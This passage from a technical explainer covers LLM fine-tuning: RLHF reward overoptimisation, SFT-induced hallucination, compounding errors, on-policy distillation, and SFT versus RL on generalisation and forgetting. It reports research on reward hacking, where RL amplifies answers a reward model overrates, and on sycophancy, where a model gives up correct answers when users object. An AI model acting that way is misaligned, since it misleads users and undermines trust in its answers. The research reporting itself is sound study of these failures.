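If the reward model overrates some kind of answer, RL will produce more of it, and the KL penalty keeps the increase small only if its coefficient $\beta$ is large enough. Suppose the SFT model gives a nonsensical answer a probability of one in a million, and the reward model mistakenly scores it two points above everything else. With $\beta = 1$, the ideal model multiplies the answer's relative probability by $e^2$, about 7, so it stays negligible. With $\beta = 0.1$, the factor is $e^{20}$, about 485 million, and the ideal model gives the nonsensical answer 99.8% of the time.

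NVIDIA found that reward models trained on pairs of responses could give high scores to long, unhelpful responses just for their length. Its own reward model instead predicted separate ratings for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, which developers can weight as needed.

Labels also reflect the mistakes and priorities of whoever made them. The InstructGPT contractors were told to put helpfulness to the user first when producing training data, even for potentially harmful requests, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. Replacing people with a language model doesn't remove the problem. On a set of deliberately difficult pairs, NVIDIA's language-model judge picked the better response 54% of the time, compared with 87% for NVIDIA's reward model and 50% for guessing.

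A model can also learn unwanted behavior from labels that judge quality correctly. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, studied the 7-billion-weight version of Olmo 3. Its developers trained it with SFT, then DPO, then RL, and *Olmo 3* (2025) reports gains from every stage. Blank and colleagues asked the model factual questions that it could answer, then had the user object, for example by telling it to acknowledge its mistake. The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after SFT and 32% of the time after DPO.

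The preference data contained no examples of a model giving in to a user's objection. In about half of the pairs, Qwen3-32B had written the chosen response and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B the rejected one, on the reasonable assumption that the larger model writes better answers. But the larger model was also 22.5 times as likely to give in when a user objected. A model trained on these pairs alone gave in 35% of the time, compared with 0.6% when the chosen and rejected labels were swapped.

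SFT on the chosen responses caused less than half the increase that DPO did, while six other losses that use rejected answers, including ORPO, caused at least as much as DPO. The contrast that let Geng and colleagues improve a model with mediocre answers evidently also passes on other differences between the two writers. Blank and colleagues tried to find and delete the responsible pairs, but removing as many as 60,000 made little difference because the signal was spread thinly across the whole dataset.

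## Why do models trained on correct examples make errors and invent facts?

A model can make errors even if every demonstration it trained on was correct. It may make a small mistake that no demonstrator made, then compound it as it continues. It may also invent facts, because the person who wrote the demonstrations knew things that the model doesn't.

### Errors that build on one another

Teacher forcing trains the model only to continue the demonstrator's text, but in use the model continues its own. If it has written "rinse it from the back with hot", it has to continue from those words, and no demonstration shows how a good writer would do that. The most likely continuation may be more advice for somebody using hot water.

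Roboticists met this problem before language modellers did. They call training on an expert's actions imitation learning. Its simplest form, behaviour cloning, works like SFT. If a self-driving car is trained on a good driver's actions, the data covers only the middle of the road, so it includes no examples of steering back from the verge. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) worked out how much this can hurt performance.

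Suppose a task takes $T$ steps, and each step costs between 0 (fine) and 1 (complete failure). In situations that the expert gets into, the learner departs from the expert's choice at an average rate of $\varepsilon$ per step. The chance that it departs at some point is then at most $T\varepsilon$. The error rate implies nothing about what the learner does afterwards, so in the worst case it fails at all $T$ steps. The extra cost is therefore at most

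$$T\varepsilon \times T = T^2\varepsilon$$

For a task of 100 steps, the expected number of failed steps is:

| Error rate per step | If mistakes don't affect later steps | If the learner never recovers from its first mistake | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 1% | 1 | 37 | 100 |

At an error rate of 1%, the bound is useless for a task of 100 steps, which can't have more than 100 failures anyway. But failures can grow much faster than the length of the task. With an error rate of 0.1%, a learner that never recovers from a mistake fails on average at 18.8 steps out of 200, nearly four times as many as in a task of 100 steps. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) also gives a formula, from a sequence-prediction problem, by which a 1% error rate leads to about 29 mistakes in 100 steps.

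They show that the limit on the extra cost is lower when the expert can recover quickly from a mistake. If a single mistake adds at most $u$ to the total cost when the expert takes over straight afterwards, the extra cost is at most $uT\varepsilon$. For example, if no mistake costs more than five steps, an error rate of 1% over 100 steps adds at most 5. Here, however, $\varepsilon$ is the error rate in situations that the *learner* gets into, which the SFT loss doesn't measure.

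Language models have some advantages over the car. The word "hot" stays in the text, and pretraining data contains plenty of corrections, so a model can continue with "or rather cold, because hot water sets the stain". Demonstrations with long reasoning often include such corrections. Many departures from the demonstrator are also harmless, like writing "cool" for "cold". But most documents stay consistent with their earlier statements, and a model that has learned this may continue with text that supports its mistake. In an April 2023 talk reported by The Decoder, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman listed continuing an earlier mistake among the reasons that models produce false statements.

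The quadratic growth also depends on what one holds constant as the task gets longer. Ross and Bagnell fix the error rate per step, while Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, fix the number of demonstrations. A longer demonstration has more steps to learn from, and if one network makes every choice, as in a language model, all of those steps help train it. Foster and colleagues prove that with the cross-entropy loss the growth is then only linear in $T$, provided that the expert always makes the same choice in the same situation and the network can match the expert exactly.

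Human writers don't meet the first condition, since two people, or one person on two days, will answer the same question differently. For experts whose choices vary, Foster and colleagues find that quadratic growth can return unless mistakes are recoverable. In their simplified tests on language generation, the quality of imitation was largely independent of length, though the results were less clear-cut than in their simulated walking task. So the bound is a poor forecast of how a language model will behave. The model's behavior depends on both how often it departs from the demonstrated answers and whether it can recover.

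### Training on the learner's own mistakes

Ross and colleagues' remedy is to collect examples of getting back. Their algorithm, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), works as follows:

1. Train the learner on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the learner act, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to the dataset, retrain on all of it, and repeat from step 2.

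They tried it on steering a kart in a racing game, with a human expert, and on Super Mario Bros., with a planning program as the expert. Under certain assumptions, after enough rounds at least one of the learners has a low error rate in the situations its own actions lead to, which is what the $uT\varepsilon$ bound requires.

For a language model, the expert would have to read a great many half-finished answers and supply the next token for each. No person would do this for long, but a stronger model can do it cheaply. In on-policy distillation, the model in training (the student) writes an answer, and a teacher model computes the probability it would have given to each token the student wrote. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, which appeared in October 2025 and names DAgger as an inspiration, penalises each token $y_t$ by

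$$\log \pi_{\text{student}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Averaged over the student's own choices, this is the KL divergence from the student to the teacher, the opposite order from SFT.

The student gives "cold", "cool" and "hot" probabilities of 0.20, 0.50 and 0.30, while the imaginary teacher from earlier gives them 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10. The student's penalty is 1.10 for writing "hot" and 0.11 for writing "cool". For "cold" it is −0.81, which is a reward.

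The teacher's probabilities can also show where an answer went wrong. In one of Thinking Machines Lab's examples, a puzzle asks about ice cubes in a frying pan, and the student does the arithmetic without accounting for the ice melting. The heaviest penalties fall on the tokens that begin the mistaken reasoning. The wrong final answer gets hardly any penalty because it follows predictably from that reasoning. RL that grades only the final answer would have marked the whole response as wrong without locating the mistake.

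The method is cheap as well. Thinking Machines Lab started with an 8-billion-weight Qwen3 base model that had reached 60% on the 2024 AIME after SFT on 400,000 prompts. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation raised the score to 70%. By extrapolation, SFT alone would have needed about 2 million prompts and 9 to 30 times as much compute, depending on whether one counts the cost of generating the demonstrations. Qwen3's developers had earlier reported a direct comparison with RL:

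| Training | AIME 2024 | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on a teacher's answers | 55.0% | not reported |
| The same, then RL | 67.6% | 17,920 |
| The same, then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 1,800 |

These gains can't all be attributed to fixing compounding errors, because on-policy distillation also reverses the order of the KL divergence, and in Thinking Machines Lab's experiment the teacher wasn't the model that had written the SFT data. The method has since been used to train MiMo and GLM-5 too, but it doesn't work with every teacher. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, presented at a 2026 conference, finds that the two models must reason in compatible ways, and that the teacher must offer abilities the student hasn't already met in training, not just score higher on tests.

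### Teaching a model to guess

Hallucinations are false statements that a model presents as fact. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that pretraining already encourages them, so SFT can't be the only cause. But in a 2023 talk, Schulman gave a reason to think that SFT adds to them.

Suppose a demonstration asks for the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo, and the answer is "Solo". If the base model learned this fact in pretraining, the demonstration trains it to answer from what it learned. But if the film came out after the pretraining data was collected, the same demonstration trains it to give a title without any basis for one. The person writing the demonstration can't tell which will happen, because they can't see which facts the model has learned.

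Goldberg (2023) argues in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* that a model trained on an answer that gives a title might just memorise the title, which is harmless but not much use. But SFT is supposed to generalise, and here the model learns to answer similar questions with a plausible title. Leo Gao's *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* (2021) makes the related point that a model imitating somebody who knows more than it does has to guess the missing information and then act as confidently as if it had known.

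If ten names look equally plausible to the model and every demonstration gives a name, the lowest cross-entropy loss it can reach without memorising comes from giving each name a probability of 0.10. It will then be wrong nine times out of ten. "I don't know" would be a better answer, but none of the demonstrations include it, so training makes it less likely.

Readers of Goldberg's post raised two objections. One was that fine-tuning can change all of a model's weights, so it may teach the model the missing fact. The other was that the SFT models in the InstructGPT evaluation hallucinated less than both GPT-3 and the RLHF models. But that evaluation covered a different kind of error, because it counted details invented in tasks where the answer should have come from a text in the prompt.

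### What happened when researchers varied the unknown facts

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested the argument on PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). They used short factual questions, such as who founded an organisation. To find which facts were unknown to the model, they asked it each question with ten different sets of worked examples, and each time collected its most probable answer and 16 random samples. They classed a fact as unknown if none of the 170 answers was right. They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on questions outside the training data.

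The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. With half of the examples unknown, accuracy peaked at 43.0%, before the model had learned most of them, and fell to 38.8% after 50 epochs, by which time it had learned them all. Datasets drawn from a single category show the effect more clearly:

| Training facts | Accuracy at its best | Accuracy after 50 epochs | After 50 epochs, on facts the base model knew well |
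|---|---|---|---|
| Base model always right | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.4% |
| Base model sometimes right | 43.6% | 43.2% | 97.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 55.8% |

(Here "right" refers to the model's most probable answer.) After training on nothing but unknown facts, all of them true, the model got nearly half of the questions wrong that it had reliably answered before. This disposes of the first objection, because the model did add the new facts and the damage came as it added them. Across all the mixtures, a simple formula described the results fairly well:

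$$\text{accuracy} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

where $k$ and $u$ are the known and unknown facts the model has learned, each as a share of the whole dataset. The pattern also held, more weakly, for kinds of question that were absent from training. Training only on facts the model knew best wasn't ideal either, since it did worse than facts the model was unsure of.

Gekhman and colleagues studied one model giving very short answers. They recommend stopping training early or removing facts the model doesn't already know from the training examples. They also note that Llama 3's developers matched their fine-tuning examples to what the model had learned in pretraining.

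In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 with 7 billion weights on multiple-choice questions to study what form its errors take. In one dataset, the correct options for familiar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D, while those for unfamiliar questions were always B or C. On new unfamiliar questions, the model shifted toward guessing B or C. A second model, trained on unfamiliar questions whose correct options were spread over all four letters, shifted toward guessing all four. The model learns what answers to unfamiliar questions usually look like, and gives similar answers when it has no better basis for answering.

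The fallback can also be "I don't know". Kang and colleagues labelled the unfamiliar examples in a set of trivia questions with this answer, and the model gave it more often the less familiar a new question was. When they assigned the same number of "I don't know" labels at random, the model said "I don't know" about equally often whether or not it knew the answer.

### Guessing or interference?

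Gekhman and colleagues suggested that their model had learned to give ungrounded answers. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, reproduced the effect in Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models but explained it differently. Accuracy on known facts held out of training peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned 8,000 new facts.

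Kaplan and colleagues trained a model on invented facts to test whether its errors came from a habit of guessing. When the facts concerned places with realistic names, such as a "Bergadena" in Greece, the model began to make mistakes about real cities like Milan, and made more as the number of facts grew. When the places had random codes for names, a million new facts did almost no damage. Since a habit of guessing shouldn't depend on what the new facts are about, this suggests that the errors come from interference, in which the network represents similar names in similar ways, so changing what it stores about one disturbs the others.

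The two accounts mostly explain different errors. Kaplan and colleagues measured the loss of facts that the model used to know, and interference now looks like the better explanation for that loss. Schulman was talking about questions whose answers the model never knew, and Kang and colleagues' results still support his account of those errors.

Interference also suggests other remedies. Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned the model briefly on known facts, froze a copy, and then penalised the model in later training when its predictions moved away from the copy's. The model learned the new facts almost as well, and the drop shrank from 15 points to about 2. At every rank they tried, LoRA did little better than full fine-tuning. Training only the attention layers prevented most of the damage, but the model then learned just 1% of the new facts. These layers contribute least in LoRA, which may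 be a reason to choose them when the aim is only to teach a manner of answering.

When the model was trained with ordinary SFT on 15,000 examples from the Alpaca data, where facts are only incidental, its factual accuracy fell 7.4 points from its peak. With the penalty, it fell 1.7 points, and the judge did not favor the answers any less.

### Building "I don't know" into the data

SFT can teach a model when to abstain if the developer first finds out what the model knows. Gekhman and colleagues did this by substituting "I don't know" for the answers to training questions that the model couldn't already answer. The model then answered 58.7% of test questions and got 61.8% of those right. As a share of all questions, wrong answers fell from 57% to 22%, while right answers fell from 43% to 36%. Goldberg therefore went too far in concluding that supervised training can't teach a model to be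 truthful about its own knowledge and that developers must use RL.

These labels fit only the model that supplied them. *KARL* (2026) points out that one model may be able to answer questions that another can't, so the developer has to repeat the testing for each model. Testing usually also requires the correct answers. *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026) avoids this requirement by using the probability that the base model gives to its own answers. A right answer had a higher probability than a wrong one in 73% to 86% of pairs, depending on the model. The researchers kept the model's confident answers as demonstrations and changed the rest to "I'm not sure". Because probability is an imperfect signal, this method will leave some confident errors in the data and remove some correct answers. Even with better labels, according to *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026), such training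 can produce a model that abstains too much or still invents answers.

Longer answers are harder, because most of them mix things the model knows with things it doesn't. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, had a second model split each demonstration into separate claims and write five questions about each claim. If the base model couldn't answer them consistently, the second model rewrote the demonstration without that claim. About a fifth of the factual claims went. The table compares a 4-billion-weight Qwen 3 model trained on the rewritten data with one trained on the originals, when asked for biographies of 500 people:

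| | Original demonstrations | Rewritten demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 4 | 252 |
| Claims supported by Wikipedia | 5,061 | 2,561 |
| Share of claims supported | 36.0% | 56.2% |

These figures imply that unsupported claims fell from about 9,000 to about 2,000. The model also gave half as much correct information and declined half of the requests. Almost all the refusals were about people the ordinary model had hallucinated about. Replacing the demonstrations with the base model's own unchecked answers didn't help, because those answers also contained invented facts.

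RL can set the balance between answering and abstaining more directly, because the reward specifies how heavily a wrong answer is penalized. In one of Kang and colleagues' experiments, a right answer earned 2 points, a wrong one lost 3, and "I don't know" scored 0. If the model has a probability $p$ of being right, answering is worthwhile only when $2p - 3(1-p) > 0$, or $p$ is above 60%. The model learned to abstain on unfamiliar questions, but it learned to guess when abstaining was penalized as much as a wrong answer.

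The same approach raised the share of true statements in biographies from 47% after SFT to 64%, and in plot summaries from 45% to 80%. To keep the reward model from overrating claims it couldn't check, Kang and colleagues trained it on graded answers from the same base model, so that the unfamiliar examples in its training data mostly had low scores. With a reward model trained on another model's answers, the figures were only 53% for biographies and 54% for plot summaries.

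Goldberg noticed that RL can't reward "I don't know" if the model never writes it. Fine-tuning the model on a few examples of abstaining before RL can teach it to do so. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that this fine-tuning can help if the developer applies it carefully, and that moderate rewards for abstaining cut wrong answers considerably without much loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

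## Does supervised fine-tuning forget more and generalise less than reinforcement learning?

Many researchers believe that SFT teaches a model to repeat its training examples while RL teaches it something it can use elsewhere, and that SFT does more damage to the model's existing abilities. The case for the second claim is stronger. For both generalisation and forgetting, the answers a model trains on seem to matter more than whether the method is SFT or RL.

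### A card game and a walk through New York

The best-known evidence is *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* by Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025). They trained an 11-billion-weight Llama 3.2 model, which accepts both images and text, on two tasks whose rules they could change.

In the card game, the model receives four playing cards and has to write an arithmetic expression that equals 24, using each card's value exactly once. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, with the new values given in the prompt. In the navigation task, the model follows written directions through real city streets, choosing one action at a time. It trained with compass directions such as "northeast" and had to use relative ones such as "slightly right" in the test.

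The researchers first trained the model with SFT, then continued training that version with either more SFT or RL, using equal compute for each. The table shows accuracy under the changed rules, measured as the share of games solved for the cards and the share of individual steps that were right for navigation.

| Task | Starting model | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, described in text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
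| Cards, shown as images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, described in text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, with images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

They also kept the rules the same and changed what the model saw. When the model was trained on black suits and tested on red ones, its success rate rose from 23.6% to 41.2% with RL and fell to 13.7% with SFT. When it was trained on routes in New York and tested in other cities, its success rate rose from 16.7% to 77.8% with RL and fell to 11.1% with SFT.

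RL's advantage in the card game was modest and depended on a checking program that told the model what was wrong with each attempt and let it try again. With only one check, RL improved performance under the new rules by half a percentage point, compared with six points with ten checks. The SFT result of 1.3% on navigation is also odd, because a model that picked among the new directions at random would have done better. The SFT model must have been giving the wrong kind of answer altogether.

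### Ignoring the instructions

*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) used the same card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The models learned Sokoban with the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right", which the test prompts renamed, for example as the numbers 1 to 4. A Qwen2.5 model trained on the answers alone solved 98% of the puzzles with the old commands but none with the new ones.

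The researchers then gave the model prompts with the new names but scored its answers by the old names, and it succeeded 93% of the time. It could still solve the puzzles but ignored the renaming. The SFT loss would lead one to expect this, because the list of commands was the same in every training prompt, so using it could not have made any demonstrated token easier to predict.

To fix this, the researchers replaced the four commands in each training example with random words and explained the words in the prompt. They also tried demonstrations with worked reasoning. The table shows results for the Qwen model, given as a range where there were several sets of new names. The last column shows results on Chu and colleagues' own test, in which the face cards count as 11, 12 and 13.

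| Training | Sokoban, renamed commands | Sokoban, larger grid and two boxes | Cards, new values |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers | 0% | 19% | 6% |
| SFT on answers, varied prompts | 84–92% | 9% | 7% |
| SFT with reasoning | 22–80% | 28% | 86% |
| SFT with reasoning, varied prompts | 97–100% | 40% | 89% |
| RL | 55–76% | 10% | 80% |

Lin and colleagues attribute most of the reported failure to prompts that don't vary. That explains the Sokoban results well. Varied prompts alone also raised success from 25% to 70% when every face card counted as 7, but they made almost no difference in the last column. Values above 10 require sums the model hasn't practised, and there the worked reasoning closed the gap.

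The comparison gives SFT one advantage, because its demonstrations with reasoning came from a Qwen3 model that the researchers had already trained successfully by RL on the same task. RL still did better in one of the harder tests, a five-card version of the game, where a Llama model solved 37% after RL and 23% after the best SFT.

### Stopping too early, and training on too little

Some experiments may have made SFT look bad by ending too soon. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, fine-tuned a Qwen3 base model with 14 billion weights on 20,480 mathematics problems with long reasoning. After one epoch it was much better at mathematics, but it had gained little on some other tests and got worse at following instructions. This is the usual finding. The researchers then continued to eight epochs, and most of the scores that had dipped recovered and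 passed the base model's:

| Test | Base model | After eight epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (AIME 2024) | 14.7% | 66.0% |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 37.5% | 55.1% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 44.1% | 63.3% |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 64.2% | 68.9% |

The recovery depended on the data and the model. With a dataset of lower-quality solutions, the programming score fell to 20.4% and the instruction-following score to 52.8%. Small models gained little or got worse even with the good data, and tended to copy the length of the reasoning without its benefits. Sixteen epochs at a high, constant learning rate damaged the larger model too, and its resistance to harmful requests weakened even during the ordinary eight epochs. These comparisons are with the base model, so they show that SFT on mathematics can help on other tasks but don't show that it helps as much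 as RL.

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, compared SFT and RL directly. They trained a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights on mathematics and tested it on twelve other kinds of reasoning. RL raised its average score on these tests from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT on one correct solution per problem matched RL in mathematics but not on the other tests.

One reason was the source of the solutions. SFT on answers from the RL-trained version of the same model generalised better than SFT on answers from a larger model, Qwen3-14B, and a 70/30 mixture of the two was better than either. On MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, the base model scored 9.2%, the RL model 45.7%, the model trained on the mixture 21.3%, and the model trained on the larger model's answers 1.1%. Most questions have ten options, so guessing would score about 10%, and the model that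 scored 1.1% presumably seldom gave its answer in the form the marking program required.

The other reason was that RL had used eight attempts at each problem, while SFT had used only one solution. Hou and colleagues therefore gave SFT as many correct solutions per problem as RL had produced, about 39,000 in all, which brought it close to RL. Adding some 98,000 incorrect attempts, so that both methods had the same total, made SFT generalise about as well as RL. This is strange because SFT trains the model to imitate every attempt, including the incorrect ones. The researchers suggest that a solution with a wrong final answer still contains many correct steps. When 90% of this larger dataset came from the RL-trained model and 10% from Qwen3-14B, SFT did better than RL.

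They think the additional solutions help because they include rare methods. A program labelled 138 methods in the solutions, most of them uncommon, and larger datasets included more of these methods. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) also proposes changing the training data, by filtering it, to narrow the gap between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in models that process images.

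SFT can thus generalise as well as RL on these tests if the prompts vary, the demonstrations include reasoning, training lasts long enough, and there are enough solutions of a kind that suits the model. But in the strongest results for SFT, much or all of the data came from a model that RL had already trained. SFT can evidently pass on what RL has found, but these experiments don't settle whether it could have achieved the same results without RL.

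### How much do fine-tuned models forget?

A model can lose abilities even when nothing in its new training data contradicts them. In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Tang, Hua and colleagues (2026) compared 19 fine-tuned models with their parents, the models they were made from. Eight were popular mathematics models and eight were programming models, all from the sharing site Hugging Face. The researchers trained the other three themselves to estimate the nutritional content of meals described in English.

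All three kinds of model improved greatly at their speciality. The mathematics models went from 11.3% to 56.0% on AIME 2024, and the programming models from 20.1% to 55.5% on LiveCodeBench. But across eleven measures of general ability, scores fell by an average of 33.2 percentage points. Two of the measures, both from the nutrition models, showed extreme drops. The score for answering in the user's language fell from 77.3% to 1.9%, and the score for noticing that a message wasn't about food fell from 98.8% to 22.6%. One nutrition model answered "Hello, world!" with an amount of carbohydrate. Without those two measures, the average drop is 23.7 points. Several of the remaining tests check the form of an answer, such as whether a program contains exactly three comment lines, so part of the loss is in following instructions rather than in knowledge.

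Tang and colleagues' remedy, SFT-as-context, uses both models without changing either. The fine-tuned model answers the question first. The parent then receives the question, that answer, and an instruction to treat the answer as helpful unless it contains concrete errors, and writes the final response. The method scored 53.8% on AIME and 53.4% on LiveCodeBench, close to the fine-tuned models, and on average came within 2.2 points of the parents on general abilities. However, it has to run two models and generate two responses for every question.

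These experiments don't include RL. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained models on one task at a time with each method and measured how performance on the other tasks changed. The SFT data were correct answers from a Llama model with 70 billion weights. For RL they used GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), in which the model writes several answers to each prompt and is updated according to how each answer's score compares with the group's average. The table shows changes in percentage points for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights. Countdown is an arithmetic game.

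| Training task | SFT, on the task | SFT, on other tasks | RL, on the task | RL, on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (IFEval) | +25.2 | −27.8 | +18.4 | −3.4 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | +11.1 | −38.5 | +14.6 | +0.2 |
| Countdown | +25.5 | −36.4 | +60.4 | +0.5 |

A Qwen2.5 model showed the same pattern, with smaller losses. Lowering the learning rate reduced forgetting during SFT, but the model then learned less of the new task, even with more epochs.

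### Distance from the original model

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, looked for a single quantity that would predict forgetting under either method. They trained a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools, with dozens of settings for each method, and again found that RL forgot less for the same improvement. The best predictor was

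$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \tau}\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_0(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x)\big)\right]$$

where $\pi_0$ is the model before training, $\pi$ is the model afterwards, and $x$ is a prompt from the *new* task $\tau$. A developer can compute this without any data from the old tasks, which is convenient, since nobody can list everything a language model was able to do before.

Training language models hundreds of times is expensive, so the researchers examined the relationship in a small network that classified pictures of clothes and handwritten digits. They then trained it further to tell even digits from odd ones. Any even digit counted as a right answer for a picture of an even digit, so the network could reach perfect accuracy in many ways. RL rewarded any right answer, while SFT trained the network on particular labels. The divergence explained 96% of the variation in how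 much the network forgot about clothes ($R^2 = 0.96$). The size of the change in the weights explained between 34% and 58%, depending on the measure. In the language models, the divergence explained 71%.

The shirt question has the same structure. The original model gives "cold" 0.20, "cool" 0.50 and "hot" 0.30, and suppose a judge accepts either of the first two. There are many ways to stop recommending hot water. A model trained always to write "cold" ends up at a divergence of $\log(1/0.20) = 1.61$ from the original. One that keeps its own acceptable answers in their original proportions, 0.29 and 0.71, ends up at $\log(1/0.70) = 0.36$. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that no other distribution without "hot" is closer, and that under certain conditions RL with right-or-wrong rewards finds the closest perfect solution the model can represent. (The proof takes the two distributions in the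 opposite order from the formula above. In the digit experiment, that order predicted forgetting almost as well, with an $R^2$ of 0.93.)

This relationship may not hold in general. Chen and colleagues report exceptions in their experiments, and Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that they can't explain why a larger divergence on one task should harm performance on another.

*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (Liang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple classifier to analyse one possible reason why SFT forgets more than RL. A teacher may answer 2 + 2 with "4", "four" or "The answer is 4". All are right, but SFT also trains the model to share the teacher's preference among them. In the classifier, an answer's score is the sum of a meaning score and a style score, both of which depend on features of the prompt. If the teacher strongly favours one expression of an answer, SFT raises that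 expression's score for prompts with features typical of the new task. When a prompt from an old task shares those features, the model can then give the favoured expression even if its meaning is wrong. RL rewards every correct expression equally, so it creates no such preference if the model starts without one. Under these conditions, Liang and colleagues prove that SFT causes errors on a task the model had mastered, even though every demonstration was correct, and that RL causes none. The result may not hold for language models, which are far more complicated and do start with preferences.

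### The loss or the data?

RL uses a different loss from SFT, learns from bad answers as well as good ones, and trains on answers the model has just written. Both groups tried to separate the effects of these differences.

Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the chemistry questions. GRPO and a simpler form of RL that ignores wrong answers both preserved old abilities well. SFT did not, and neither did SimPO, a preference method that uses wrong answers but trains only on data the model didn't generate itself. The simpler form of RL amounts to SFT on correct answers that the model has just produced, so the cross-entropy loss doesn't necessarily cause forgetting. In the digit experiment, SFT on the labels with the smallest possible divergence forgot even less than RL.

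Chen and colleagues reached the same conclusion in a different way. Removing the KL penalty from RL made little difference in most of their experiments, so the penalty wasn't what protected the model from forgetting. They also tried ordinary SFT with answers the model wrote itself, generating new ones at the start of each epoch and training on the correct ones. The model learned the task as well as it did from a larger model's answers, and forgot little or nothing.

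In one of their experiments, SFT caused severe forgetting even though it used correct answers collected once from the original model. Shenfeld and colleagues' proof suggests that this should be safe, because those answers come from the distribution of correct answers closest to the original model. The forgetting probably occurs because the proof concerns the whole distribution and the dataset contains only a sample of it. Repeated training on the sample moves the model away from that distribution and toward those particular answers. GRPO makes no update when all the sampled answers to a prompt are right, because none is better than the average, whereas SFT keeps updating until the demonstrated answer has a probability of 1.

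The source of the data explains most of the difference, and the loss matters because it keeps changing the model. The order of the KL divergence, a common explanation, is a poor guide. The SFT order penalises a model for leaving things out, but it doesn't directly protect old abilities because it only penalises leaving out what is in the demonstrations, and the old abilities aren't there. In Chen and colleagues' simulations with bell curves, the SFT order forgot slightly less than the RL order when the model was a single curve. It forgot more when the model had separate curves for old and new tasks, which is arguably closer to a language model.

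### One answer per prompt

The same lack of a stopping point makes a model's answers less varied. If each prompt has only one demonstration, the loss is lowest when the model always gives that answer.

Varied answers matter whenever somebody samples more than once. Two models might each solve half of a set of problems on the first attempt. If one always gives the same answer to a given problem, 16 attempts still solve only half. If the other has an even chance of solving each problem on every attempt, 16 attempts solve nearly all of them. RL also needs varied answers, since it can't reward an approach the model never tries.

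*Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes the SFT update as a transfer of logit from every other token to the demonstrated one, which continues until the others have almost no probability left. The simplest form of GEM, the paper's alternative, transfers logit only from the model's current most likely token and stops once the demonstrated token has become the most likely.

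In the shirt example, one step of this kind moves 0.50 from the logit of "cool" to that of "cold":

| | "cold" | "cool" | "hot" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| GEM, when it stops | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| SFT, after ten steps | 0.93 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

GEM keeps the answers varied, but it also makes the bad advice to use hot water slightly more likely than before. Ordinary SFT removes nearly all the bad advice along with the good alternatives. Variety helps only if the model's other answers are worth having or if something later selects among them.

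Li and colleagues tested the full version of GEM, which is more flexible, on models with 3 to 70 billion weights. It did about as well as SFT on the tasks and gave more varied answers. With repeated sampling, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights scored 5 points higher in chat and 8 points higher in programming after GEM than after SFT, and GEM often matched other methods with half as many samples. It also reduced the loss of earlier abilities by 83%, which fits the idea that forgetting and loss of variety share a cause.

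### Giving unlikely tokens less weight

Other repairs keep the SFT data but change how strongly the model fits them. One is probability-weighted SFT, which Wu and colleagues (2025) proposed under the name dynamic fine-tuning (DFT). The reasoning starts by writing the SFT gradient for a demonstrated answer $y^*$ as if it came from RL:

$$\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y^*) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}\{y = y^*\}}{\pi_\theta(y)}\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y)\right]$$

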